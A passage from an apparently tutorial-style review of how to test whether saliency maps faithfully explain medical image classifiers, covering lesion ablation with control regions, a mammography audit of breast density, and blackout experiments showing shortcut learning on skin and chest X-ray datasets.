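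Removing the lesion lowers the probability of cancer from 0.88 to 0.65. With a threshold of one half, the diagnosis stays the same, so someone who recorded only the diagnosis would miss the effect. The remaining logit of 0.6 could come from other tissue, from a shortcut, from traces of the mass that the fill left behind, or from a constant that the network adds to every score.

One image is still limited evidence. Ablating the lesion caused the largest of the six drops, which would happen one time in six if the lesion were no different from the control regions. With 19 control regions the chance would be one in 20, but the breast doesn't have room for that many, so the evidence has to come from many patients.

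The same control regions can also be used to check the map. If the lesion contains 12% of the total saliency and the control regions contain 2% each on average, the map and the ablation both single out the lesion. A map that gave all six regions about 2% would fail to show that the output depends on the lesion.

Different networks' logits may not be on the same scale, because some networks assign their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Jaheen divided each logit by a temperature, a number chosen so that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. With a temperature of 2, the reliance in this example would be 0.6.

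### Images with several lesions

If an image has several lesions, researchers can remove each one separately and check whether the lesions with the most saliency cause the largest drops in the model's output. Each drop reflects the removal of a whole lesion, so they should compare it with the total saliency inside the lesion's outline. The average per pixel would make a small bright lesion look more important than a large one that contributes more overall.

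Redundancy complicates the comparison. The table gives invented results for three lesions, with the effect of the control regions already subtracted.

| Lesion | Share of total saliency | Drop when removed alone | Drop averaged over all orders of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 30% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Removing A and C together lowers the logit by 1.3, far more than the 0.5 sum of their separate drops, because each can partly substitute for the other. Removing B lowers it by 1.1 whether or not the others are present. The last column shows each lesion's effect averaged over every order in which the three could be removed. These averages add up to 2.4, the drop when all three are removed.

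The separate drops suggest that the map gives A far too much saliency and is about right to give C little. The averages show that C matters almost as much as A, so the map underrates C. Calculating the averages takes eight runs, one for each combination of present and missing lesions, plus the control runs. Each additional lesion doubles the number of combinations, so this isn't practical for a scan with dozens of lesions.

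The ranking in a single image is also weak evidence, since a random map would order three lesions correctly one time in six. Ranking the lesions within each image and combining the results across patients makes more sense.

An ordinary classifier produces one logit for the whole image, so its map has to be divided among the lesions using their outlines. Segmentation networks, which label individual pixels, allow a separate map for each lesion. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* extends SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++ to produce such maps, using 4,023 MRI scans from 687 patients. Each map is meant to show what led the network to detect and outline one lesion, so the matching ablation would measure the change in the output for that lesion only.

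### Jaheen's mammography audit

Jaheen combined lesion ablation with several other tests to find out whether saliency maps are worse for women with dense breasts. Dense breasts contain a lot of fibrous and glandular tissue, which can hide cancers because many of them also look white on a mammogram. If the maps are worse for these women, the patients whose mammograms are hardest to read receive the least reliable explanations.

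The images came from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of digitized film mammograms in which radiologists have outlined the lesions. The main analysis used the 1,345 views with a malignant lesion and a known breast density, of which 632 showed dense breasts and 713 did not. Jaheen trained three architectures (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) five times each, leaving out different patients each time, so that every view could be tested on networks that had not been trained on that patient's images. The average AUC for telling malignant from benign was 0.79, lower in dense breasts (0.755) than in the others (0.820).

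For each view, Jaheen computed Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps and scored their localization in two ways. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point is within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance of a random hit is the area of that zone divided by the area of the breast. The other score, the energy lift, compares the saliency per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast:

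$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B\setminus M|}$$

$E$ is the lesion's share of the saliency, $|M|$ is its area and $|B\setminus M|$ is the area of the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. If such a lesion had 5% of the saliency, it would have about four times as much per pixel as the rest of the breast, an energy lift of 2 bits. (Jaheen also mixed 1% of a uniform map into every map, because the logarithm is undefined if the lesion has no saliency at all.)

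Jaheen tested faithfulness by filling between 1% and 20% of the breast with ROAD's interpolation, starting with either the most or the least salient pixels, and calculating the symmetric relevance gain. The gain was positive in 94% to 99% of views, so the score fell further when the most salient pixels were filled first. Yet the peaks of the Grad-CAM maps hit only 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts.

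These results are compatible. The pointing game uses only the map's peak, while the removal test covers up to 20% of the breast, about 15 times the area of the median lesion. A map's peak can therefore miss the lesion even if the map ranks the lesion highly. The network may also be using tissue outside the lesion, in which case a faithful map should peak there.

A positive gain is also a low standard for a single view, since a random map would have one about half the time. A map that merely gave glandular tissue higher saliency than fat might also do well, if replacing fat hardly changes the score. The result is good evidence that the maps contain some information about what the networks use, but it doesn't show that they mark all of it.

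The table gives the gap between dense and other breasts for each localization score and for reliance. Negative numbers mean lower scores in dense breasts, and brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The adjusted gaps come from a regression that controls for the kinds of lesions and images.

| Measure | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lift in bits: Grad-CAM | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
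| Energy lift in bits: Integrated Gradients | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Energy lift in bits: occlusion | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
| Hits per 100 cancers: Grad-CAM | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) |
| Hits per 100 cancers: Integrated Gradients | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) |
| Hits per 100 cancers: occlusion | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |
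| Lesion-specific reliance (logit) | −0.34 (−0.52 to −0.16) | −0.24 (−0.46 to −0.02) |

Before adjustment, every map type was clearly worse in dense breasts. Most of the change after adjustment comes from lesion type. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the malignant lesions were calcifications, compared with 31.8% in other breasts, and calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses. The higher share of calcifications alone would produce a gap of about half a bit.

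The adjustment may remove too much. If dense tissue hides masses, a larger share of the cancers radiologists find will be calcifications, so the type of lesion is partly a consequence of density. Jaheen also tried adjusting only for breast size, the view and a marker of the scanner or site, none of which density could affect by hiding lesions. Grad-CAM's gap was then −0.51 bits (−0.90 to −0.12). Which figure is fairer depends on how much density affects the lesions that radiologists find, which can't be determined from these data.

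Occlusion was the only method with a significant adjusted gap in the main test. That result is fragile, because it came mostly from EfficientNet, which had a gap of −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50 and −0.52 for ConvNeXt. The regression also assumed that lesion type, lesion area and the other factors affect all three map types equally. A regression without that assumption fitted the data better and reduced Occlusion's gap to −0.24 bits, close to Grad-CAM's −0.17 and Integrated Gradients' −0.19, and none of the three was significant. The adjusted gaps in hits were not significant either after correction for multiple tests.

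Three controls help show where the unadjusted gaps come from. One is a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there stand out less. All three map types had larger gaps than the filter, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for occlusion.

In another control, Jaheen replaced the trained weights with random ones. The resulting Grad-CAM maps, and the Integrated Gradients maps for ResNet-50, had no density gap. The trained weights therefore contribute to the gap.

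Lesion ablation supports the same conclusion. The networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts, with a gap of −0.34 before adjustment and −0.24 afterwards. A faithful map should give less saliency to a lesion that the network uses less, so part of the poorer localization may accurately reflect the networks. Someone who had measured only localization would probably have blamed the saliency methods. However, the adjusted figure is exploratory, and its interval nearly reaches 0. The gap also doesn't show how much the networks relied on lesions in either group, since averages of 1.20 and 0.86 would give the same −0.34 as averages of 0.34 and 0.

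The study is a preprint based on one collection of film images, and it needs repeating on digital mammograms. Most of its results come from one training run per network. When Jaheen trained the networks twice more and recomputed the Grad-CAM maps, the adjusted gap varied as much between runs as between architectures.

The task is also easier than screening, because every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so cancers completely hidden by dense tissue are missing from the data. The networks learned to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones and never trained on a breast without a lesion. Filling in the only lesion therefore creates a kind of image they haven't seen, however realistic the fill is. Filling in control regions can't correct for this because it leaves the lesion in place.

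### Replacing masses across a whole test set

A simpler version of lesion ablation measures how well a classifier performs on a whole group of scans after the lesions are removed. Major and colleagues tried this in the paper on the edges of masses and again in a companion paper, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020). Both papers used a MobileNet classifier that separates mammograms with masses from healthy ones, and tested it on 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy scans.

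They filled the holes with an inpainting network trained only on healthy mammograms. Its filters use only the known pixels around a hole and scale up the result to compensate for the missing ones. The hole shrinks with each layer until it closes.

| Test images | AUC, Lenis and colleagues | AUC, Major and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Masses replaced | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Tissue in healthy scans replaced | 0.89 | 0.88 |

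Replacing healthy tissue hardly changed the AUC, while replacing masses lowered it in both papers. The researchers concluded that the classifier is sensitive to the masses and that the fill itself does little damage. Lenis and colleagues also replaced healthy tissue in chest X-rays for a tuberculosis classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.88. They had no outlines of the tuberculosis lesions, so they couldn't test the effect of replacing them.

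The small size of the drop is more striking. A classifier that relied only on the masses should fall to an AUC of about 0.5 once they are removed, but this one still scored 0.86 or 0.83. The random sampling of the holes may have left parts of some masses in place, or the inpainting may have preserved some of the evidence. The classifier could also be using something other than the masses. The scans with masses came from CBIS-DDSM and the healthy ones from the older DDSM collection, so any difference in how the two collections process their images could help it tell them apart.

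The AUC also hides changes in individual patients' scores, because it depends only on their order. Suppose every scan with a mass has a logit of 5 and every healthy scan has a logit of 0. If replacing the masses lowers the logit from 5 to 1, the AUC is still 1, even though the classifier relied heavily on the masses. Measuring the drop in each image's logit, as Jaheen did, avoids this problem and allows a comparison with that image's saliency map.

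### Adding lesions to healthy images

Researchers can also add lesions to a healthy image. If the network uses such lesions, its score for the disease should rise. This tests whether a lesion is sufficient for a score in an otherwise healthy image, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*, cut lesions out of photographs of diabetic eyes, smoothed their edges and blended them into photographs of healthy retinas. They added between 6 and 14 microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, to one healthy image and between 5 and 13 haemorrhages to another. Both appear as small, dark red spots with clear edges and are easy to transplant. They left out soft exudates and new blood vessels because their edges are too indistinct to cut out cleanly.

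The researchers tested 16 networks from four families and computed ScoreCAM maps for the altered images. As the number of lesions rose, the highlighted area in VGG16's maps concentrated more on the added lesions, and the other networks' maps shifted similarly. They took this as a sign that the networks can detect changes in the number of lesions.

The evidence is weak because the researchers compared the maps only by eye, with one healthy image for each type of lesion. The maps also came from ScoreCAM, which did badly in the same study. When the researchers removed pixels in order of saliency, ScoreCAM's curves fluctuated so much that they excluded it from their other measurements.

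The network's own output would have been better evidence. On the clinical grading scale, microaneurysms alone mean mild disease and added haemorrhages raise the grade to moderate, so the correct output is known in advance. A fuller test would record the probability of each grade as the number of lesions rises. It would also paste in patches of healthy retina with the same smoothed edges, because a network might respond to the pasting rather than to the lesion. These patches would serve the same purpose as control regions in a removal test.

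### Artificial lesions

With real lesions, nobody knows for certain which features distinguish the classes. Oliveira and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing artificial lesions on brain MRI slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age. Each slice received three to five lesions, either all regular or all irregular in shape, and the network had to classify the slice by lesion shape.

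The researchers defined the shapes by compactness, $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is the area and $p$ the perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square 0.79. Regular lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Shape was the only systematic difference between the classes, so the researchers knew exactly which pixels carried the information.

They trained VGG-16 networks that had started either from ImageNet photographs or from a task of telling male from female brains on MRI. To score a saliency map, they counted the lesion pixels in the slice, took the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map and calculated how many of those lay inside the lesions:

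$$\mathrm{EP} = \frac{|\text{top-ranked pixels} \cap \text{lesion pixels}|}{|\text{lesion pixels}|}$$

If the lesions cover 200 pixels and 120 of the 200 most salient pixels are inside them, the score is 0.6. For comparison, the researchers also scored two edge detectors and the saliency maps of a network with random weights.

Almost all the networks were more than 90% accurate, and the comparison used only the 2,371 test slices that every network classified correctly. Even so, the scores of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. Most maps found some of the lesions but not all of them. Deconvolution was especially noisy with networks pretrained on ImageNet, producing a regular grid over the whole brain. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI had better maps with every method.

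These faults are serious for someone who wants to know where the relevant lesions are, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness. All the lesions in a slice have the same kind of shape, so the network may need only one, and a faithful map could then leave out the others. The researchers multiplied the lesions into the scan, so each lesion's brightness varies with the brain tissue underneath, and a network could also use nearby tissue to correct for that. Such tissue is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the class but still affects the output.

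Ablation could distinguish between these possibilities, and artificial lesions are unusually well suited to it because the original slice shows exactly what tissue each lesion replaced. Researchers could restore the tissue under one lesion at a time and see which lesions the output depends on. The test should leave at least one lesion in place, because a slice with no lesions belongs to neither class.

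*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses this benchmark with slices reduced to 128 by 128 pixels and again treats the lesion pixels as the exact correct answer.

### Hiding and keeping organs in prostate MRI

The same approach works for organs. In *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images acquired during routine prostate radiotherapy*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell which of two MRI scans of the same patient came first. The scans were taken before each treatment session, two days apart on average. The task tests whether the network can detect changes during radiotherapy, though it isn't a diagnosis. They trained one version only on pairs from the first and last sessions, and another on all possible pairs.

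The researchers tested both versions on 152 patients with 732 pairs of scans. They hid the prostate, the bladder or both, first by blanking out the organ itself and then by blanking out a box around it. They also tried keeping only the organ, or only its shape with no image inside. A segmentation network outlined the organs. The table gives the change in accuracy from baselines of 0.95 for first and last sessions and 0.91 for all pairs.

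| Input | Organ | First and last sessions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ blanked out | Prostate | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| | Bladder | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| | Both | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Box blanked out | Prostate | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| | Bladder | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| | Both | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Only the organ kept | Prostate | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| | Bladder | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| | Both | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Only the shape kept | Prostate | −0.05 | −0.16 |
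| | Bladder | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| | Both | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Blanking out the prostate lowered accuracy on first and last sessions by only 0.03, and keeping only the prostate lowered it by the same amount. The first result alone is therefore not evidence that the prostate hardly matters. The prostate was almost sufficient for this task without being necessary, so the rest of the scan must contain much of the same information.

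Blanking out an organ along its outline leaves its size and shape visible. The prostate swelled during treatment, so the hole still carried information, and the prostate's shape alone was enough for an accuracy of 0.90. Blanking out a box hides the shape, which may be why it reduced performance more. But a box also removes more of the surrounding tissue, and without testing boxes of the same size elsewhere in the scan, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to that.

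The Grad-CAM maps peaked in somewhat different places, most often in the urine-filled interior of the bladder (20.5%) and on the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis (19.2%). Park and colleagues suggest that the joint may have provided context. The test that kept only the prostate and bladder removed the joint along with everything else, and accuracy fell by 0.03 for first and last sessions and by 0.08 for all pairs, so most of the network's performance didn't require the joint. Blanking out the joint alone, and then a control region of the same size, would show whether the network used the joint when it was present.

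## When the map, the lesion and the prediction disagree

For each image, researchers check whether the saliency map marks the lesion and whether removing the lesion lowers the model's output more than removing control regions does. Each of the four possible combinations of results has more than one explanation.

### Four outcomes

| Map | Removing the lesion | Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
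|---|---|---|---|
| On the lesion | Lowers the output | The network uses the lesion and the map shows this; or the network uses the lesion, but the method marks anything conspicuous | Compute the map again with random weights. If it still marks the lesion, the agreement is weak evidence for the map |
| On the lesion | Changes little | The map is wrong; or other lesions or nearby tissue can replace the lesion; or the output is saturated; or the fill left evidence behind | Remove all lesions together, widen the margin, record the logit and try another fill. If the output still barely changes, the map is probably wrong |
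| Off the lesion | Lowers the output | The map is wrong; or the network also uses something else, and the map shows only that | Remove the marked region. A large drop means the map is incomplete, and no drop suggests it is wrong |
| Off the lesion | Changes little | The network uses something else, which the map shows; or the map is wrong about that too; or another lesion can replace this one | Remove the marked region. A large drop supports the map |

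The invented mammogram with the printed label belongs in the second row because the map marked the mass but the logit depended on the label.

Saliency and prediction changes both vary by degree, so researchers have to decide how much saliency counts as "on the lesion" and how large a drop counts as a change. They should set both limits before they see the results, because otherwise they could move an image that doesn't suit them from one row to another.

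### Maps that miss the lesion

Most published comparisons measure only which area the map highlights. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, seven common saliency methods located disease less well than radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others drew a second set to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the second set's (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often.

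The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but higher than theirs for consolidation and atelectasis (areas of filled or collapsed lung). The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area or the classifier used something beside the device.

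On mammograms, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, went further and drew a conclusion about the networks. They collected mammograms from 191 Finnish women whose cancers had come to light at screening and from 191 healthy women of the same ages. Two radiologists outlined the lesions in 370 images. The researchers then ran four published detection systems, computed Grad-CAM maps and kept the pixels above a cut-off. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient,

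$$D = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the marked area and $B$ is the lesion. A perfect match scores 1.

| System | AUC | Median Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| End2End | 0.688 | 0.042 |
| DMV-CNN | 0.571 | 0.380 |
| GMIC | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| GLAM | 0.528 | 0.108 |

The system that detected cancer best had the lowest overlap. Pertuz and colleagues concluded that the systems do not rely on lesions as their main cue, and that successful detection draws on large areas of the breast. They chose the cut-offs that gave the greatest overlap, so a poor cut-off can't explain the low scores.

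The conclusion still doesn't follow. End2End's maps were bright over a large part of each mammogram, regardless of where the lesion was. A marked area that contains the whole lesion but is 47 times as large has a Dice coefficient of 0.042, so a network could use the lesion and still score this low because its map is too coarse to show it. The comparison between systems is also weak evidence, because the best of four systems would have the lowest overlap one time in four even if overlap had nothing to do with performance. GMIC and GLAM were also designed to learn to focus on small regions, which affects their overlap regardless of what they rely on.

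The networks also performed poorly on the Finnish images. GLAM did no better than chance, and End2End fell short of the AUC of 0.95 that its developers had reported on other images. Maps from a network that can barely detect cancer are weak evidence of how an accurate network detects it. Filling in the 370 outlined lesions and running the four systems again would have tested the conclusion directly.

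### Plausible maps of wrong predictions

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes as well as correct predictions. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists have drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding, and kept the boxes on which two of three radiologists agreed. They computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks: DenseNet-121, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and a Swin transformer.

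Even when the prediction was correct, little of the saliency fell inside the boxes. The best score was 0.153, where 1 would mean all of it did. In one type of false positive, the network predicted the wrong disease but the map highlighted a real abnormality. Saliency inside the boxes in these cases exceeded the calculated chance level by 9.8%, a difference far too consistent to be luck. A reviewer who saw diseased tissue highlighted might well have accepted the wrong diagnosis.

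A saliency map that highlights the lesion could be perfectly faithful even when the network predicts the wrong disease, because the map indicates only where the evidence is and the error is in interpreting it. If the network mistakes one kind of shadow for another, it has still used the shadow, and removing it should lower the score for the wrong disease.

The networks also missed some findings even though their maps covered the right place. Zain and colleagues call these misses "attentive". They made up 51.4% of the Swin transformer's misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The heart is large and always in much the same position, so a map can easily cover it by accident. Each map was computed for the class with the highest score. When a network misses a finding, the highest score may belong to a different class, and then the map doesn't show how the finding affected the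 score for its own class.

Zain and colleagues advise reviewers not to treat overlap as evidence that a diagnosis is correct. They also found that DenseNet-121's maps narrowly failed a weight randomization test, with a correlation of 0.512 between maps made before and after randomization, while the other two networks' maps passed. The rule about the highest-scoring class excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis from the audit.

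### What low overlap can mean

Three networks can have equally low overlap for different reasons. Suppose each network's map has 3% of its saliency inside the lesion and a bright patch elsewhere. The table gives invented drops in the logit, with the effect of control regions subtracted.

| Network | Drop on removing the lesion | Drop on removing the bright patch | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.0 | The network uses the lesion and the map is wrong |
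| B | 0.0 | 1.5 | The network uses something else and the map is right |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | The network uses both and the map is incomplete |

A localization score would rank the three maps equally. Network B's map is the most faithful, but a hospital should worry most about network B. Replacing its saliency method would not help, because the fault is in the network. Network A's fault is in its maps, so the network may be safe to use without them.

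In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (2021), Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues came close to this kind of comparison. They compared 14 saliency methods with expert outlines, using networks for two eye diseases. Besides measuring overlap, they ran a deletion test on each map and another with the expert outline in place of the map. If a network uses only what the expert outlined, removing the outlined pixels first should be about the best possible removal order.

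The test for diabetic retinopathy used 81 photographs of the retina and replaced large patches with random noise. Removing patches according to the lesion outlines lowered the model's output about as fast as removing them according to the best saliency maps. The lesions were widespread and each patch covered 1/64 of the image, so the test was too coarse to distinguish the outlines from the maps.

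The other disease was the neovascular form of age-related macular degeneration, in which fluid collects in or under the retina. Here Ayhan and colleagues used 52 cross-sectional scans and much smaller patches. At first, removing patches lowered the output equally whether the outline or the maps guided the removal. Once the outlined fluid was gone, following the outline had no more effect than removing patches at random, but following the maps continued to lower the output. They concluded that the networks also used the fovea, the central pit of the retina, which the expert had not outlined. Fluid changes the fovea's shape, so this would be reasonable evidence rather than a shortcut.

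The result is good evidence against treating the expert outline as the correct map, but weaker evidence about whether the prediction depends on the fovea. The map-guided order replaces thousands of tiny patches, which may be scattered, and noisy patches can damage a prediction whatever they cover. Removing the fovea alone, and then a control region of the same size elsewhere in the retina, would settle whether the prediction depends on the fovea.

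Ayhan and colleagues based some of their other conclusions only on the maps. Large haemorrhages received almost no saliency, and large pools of fluid were bright at the edges and dark inside. They took this to mean that the networks largely ignored large haemorrhages and recognised large pools by their boundaries. But gradients are often close to 0 inside uniform areas, so the maps might look like this even if the networks relied on the whole lesion. Guided backpropagation, the method they recommend, also resembled an edge detector more than the other methods did in the randomization experiments. They had outlines of the haemorrhages, so they could have tested whether the networks ignored the large ones by removing those separately.

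### A marked lesion that makes little difference

A saliency map may be wrong if it marks a lesion whose removal barely changes the model's output, but several other explanations need to be ruled out first.

Removing one lesion may leave the prediction unchanged because another lesion is enough to support it. Researchers can test this by removing all the lesions together. The output may also be saturated, in which case recording the logit instead of the probability helps. But a network can saturate in an earlier layer, and then the logit stops responding too.

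Some lesions get high saliency because they are conspicuous. A dense white mass has sharp edges and high pixel values, which some methods highlight regardless of what the network uses. One way to check for this is to compare the map with the output of a filter that uses no classifier, as in Jaheen's audit. Another is to compute a map for a different class, because a method that marks the mass equally strongly for "benign" and "malignant" may be responding to the mass's appearance.

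Finally, the tissue around the lesion may contain evidence. Tumours can distort or swell the surrounding tissue, and removing only the area inside a tight outline leaves those changes in the image. Researchers can test how a network combines a lesion with its surroundings by removing the lesion in one run and keeping only the lesion in another.

| What the network uses | Lesion removed | Only the lesion kept |
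|---|---|---|
| The lesion alone | Large drop | Little change |
| The surroundings alone | Little change | Large drop |
| Either one is enough | Little change | Little change |
| Both are necessary | Large drop | Large drop |

Removing the lesion isn't enough to distinguish the second row from the third. In both, a map that marks the lesion looks wrong, but in the third row the lesion alone could have produced the score.

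*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes an experiment on three segmentation networks. For each network, the researchers selected 161 to 191 lesions that it had detected in the intact scans, all close to the average size. They set everything outside the lesion to 0, then gradually restored the surrounding tissue, up to 35 mm from the lesion's edge.

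Two of the networks, a U-Net and an nnU-Net, detected all their lesions again only after the researchers had restored 7 mm of tissue around each one. A third, the transformer-based Swin UNETR, needed 13 mm. A round lesion of 100 cubic millimetres has a radius of about 2.9 mm, so adding 7 mm on every side gives a region with about 40 times the volume.

A large drop when only the lesion remains could mean that the network needs both the lesion and its surroundings, or that it uses the surroundings alone. In another experiment, the researchers copied a lesion into white matter that had none in 10 patients, and the U-Net detected it. The tissue around the copy was healthy, so the surroundings alone can't have caused the detection. When they placed the same lesion outside the skull, the network missed it, even with 3 mm of its original surroundings attached. The network therefore seems to need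 a bright spot inside healthy brain tissue.

The saliency maps fit this explanation. On the type of scan where these lesions look bright, the gradient was positive inside the lesion and negative around it, as expected from a network that detects contrast. Brightening the lesion or darkening its surroundings would therefore raise the score. Still, the 7 mm figure may be too high. The training data contained nothing like a lesion surrounded by a constant value, with a sharp edge where the tissue stops, and that edge may have caused some of the missed detections.

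These networks depend on the lesion, so removing it should lower their output sharply. They are not an example of a marked lesion whose removal makes no difference, but they do show that the region a network uses can be much larger than the expert's outline, so a faithful map may extend well beyond it.

### Accurate classification without the lesion

In several experiments, classifiers still reached good accuracy when the diseased area was completely hidden. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) blacked out skin lesions in three stages. They first covered the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible, and then with a box, which hid the shape but not the approximate size. In the last stage, the box covered about 70% of the image even when the lesion was small.

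Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained an Inception v4 network on each version of 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive and tested it on the same version, repeating each experiment with ten different splits of the data. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), they then replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images and repeated the experiment. The table gives the AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions.

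| Lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Under a box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With most of the image black and no lesion visible, the network still scored 0.711. Completely blank images gave 0.5, as expected. A network trained on ISIC and tested on a different collection, the Atlas of Dermoscopy, scored similarly, at 0.715 with the largest box.

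The 2019 paper compares these scores with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 dermatologists. The dermatologists looked at a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is only rough.

Replacing the background lowered the score by 0.113 when the largest box hid the lesion, but by only 0.048 when the lesion was visible, so the background mattered more when the lesion was hidden. This is a reason for caution with all such experiments, because a network trained on images with the lesion hidden will learn to use whatever remains. The score of 0.598 is also slightly suspicious. Neither the lesion nor the original skin is visible, but the box is centred on the lesion and is bigger for the largest lesions, so its size and position could reveal something about the diagnosis.

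Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to rectangular boxes because a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis. They used masks that preserved the shape, but a network trained on those images did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful information. This fits the table, where, with the original background, hiding the shape as well as the interior lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

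Chest X-rays gave a more extreme result early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many researchers had trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVID-19 images from one public collection and other X-rays from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with the lungs hidden. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square of 300 by 300 pixels and trained the AlexNet network to identify the source.

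The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and reached 0.999 for three pairs. By comparison, the cited AUC for detecting pneumonia in one of the collections, with the lungs visible, was 0.76. If all the COVID-19 images come from one source, a classifier could therefore appear to diagnose the disease by recognising the source.

Maguolo and Nanni then trained AlexNet to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the other three and tested it on the one left out, again with the lungs covered. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two collections and to 0.36 for the third, which consists of children's X-rays. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to rate the children's X-rays as more likely to be COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images. The cues that worked on the training collections were of little use, or misleading, on a new one.

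*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans and found that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

### Retraining and reliance

None of these blackout experiments tested a diagnostic network trained on intact images. Bissoto and Maguolo trained their networks on images with the areas already blacked out. As with ROAR, the results show that the remaining pixels contain useful information, but not that a network would use it if the lesion were also visible.

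The score after retraining gives an approximate ceiling for how well the network trained on intact images could do on the same covered images. On the skin images with the largest box, the retrained network scored 0.711. The network trained on intact images could score anywhere from about 0.5 to roughly that figure, since it can't use information the box has covered. A score near 0.7 would mean it had learned to use the background even though the lesion was visible during training. A score near 0.5 would mean either that it hadn't, or that the black box had disrupted it so badly that the background no longer helped.

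| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does the rest of the image contain information about the label? | Remove the lesions, train a new network and test it |
| Does this network use the lesion? | Remove the lesion, run the unchanged network and compare with control regions |
| Does this network use a particular part of the background? | Leave the lesion in place, remove that part and run the unchanged network |

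Retraining is a good test of a dataset, and researchers can run it before building a classifier. If a network can tell the classes apart with the disease hidden, any classifier trained on the dataset could learn a shortcut. A hospital deciding whether to use an existing classifier needs the other two experiments.

Evidence that classifiers take such shortcuts in practice must come from networks trained on ordinary images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, cite DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who showed that COVID-19 classifiers had learned features of how hospitals acquire images rather than signs of disease.

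### Removing annotations from chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for a shortcut inside a vision transformer. Hospitals often stamp text such as a facility code in the corner of an X-ray. One of the 144 attention heads in a standard transformer stood out because it put up to 35% of its attention on a single patch. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, this head attended much more to the top-left corner than to the centre of the image.

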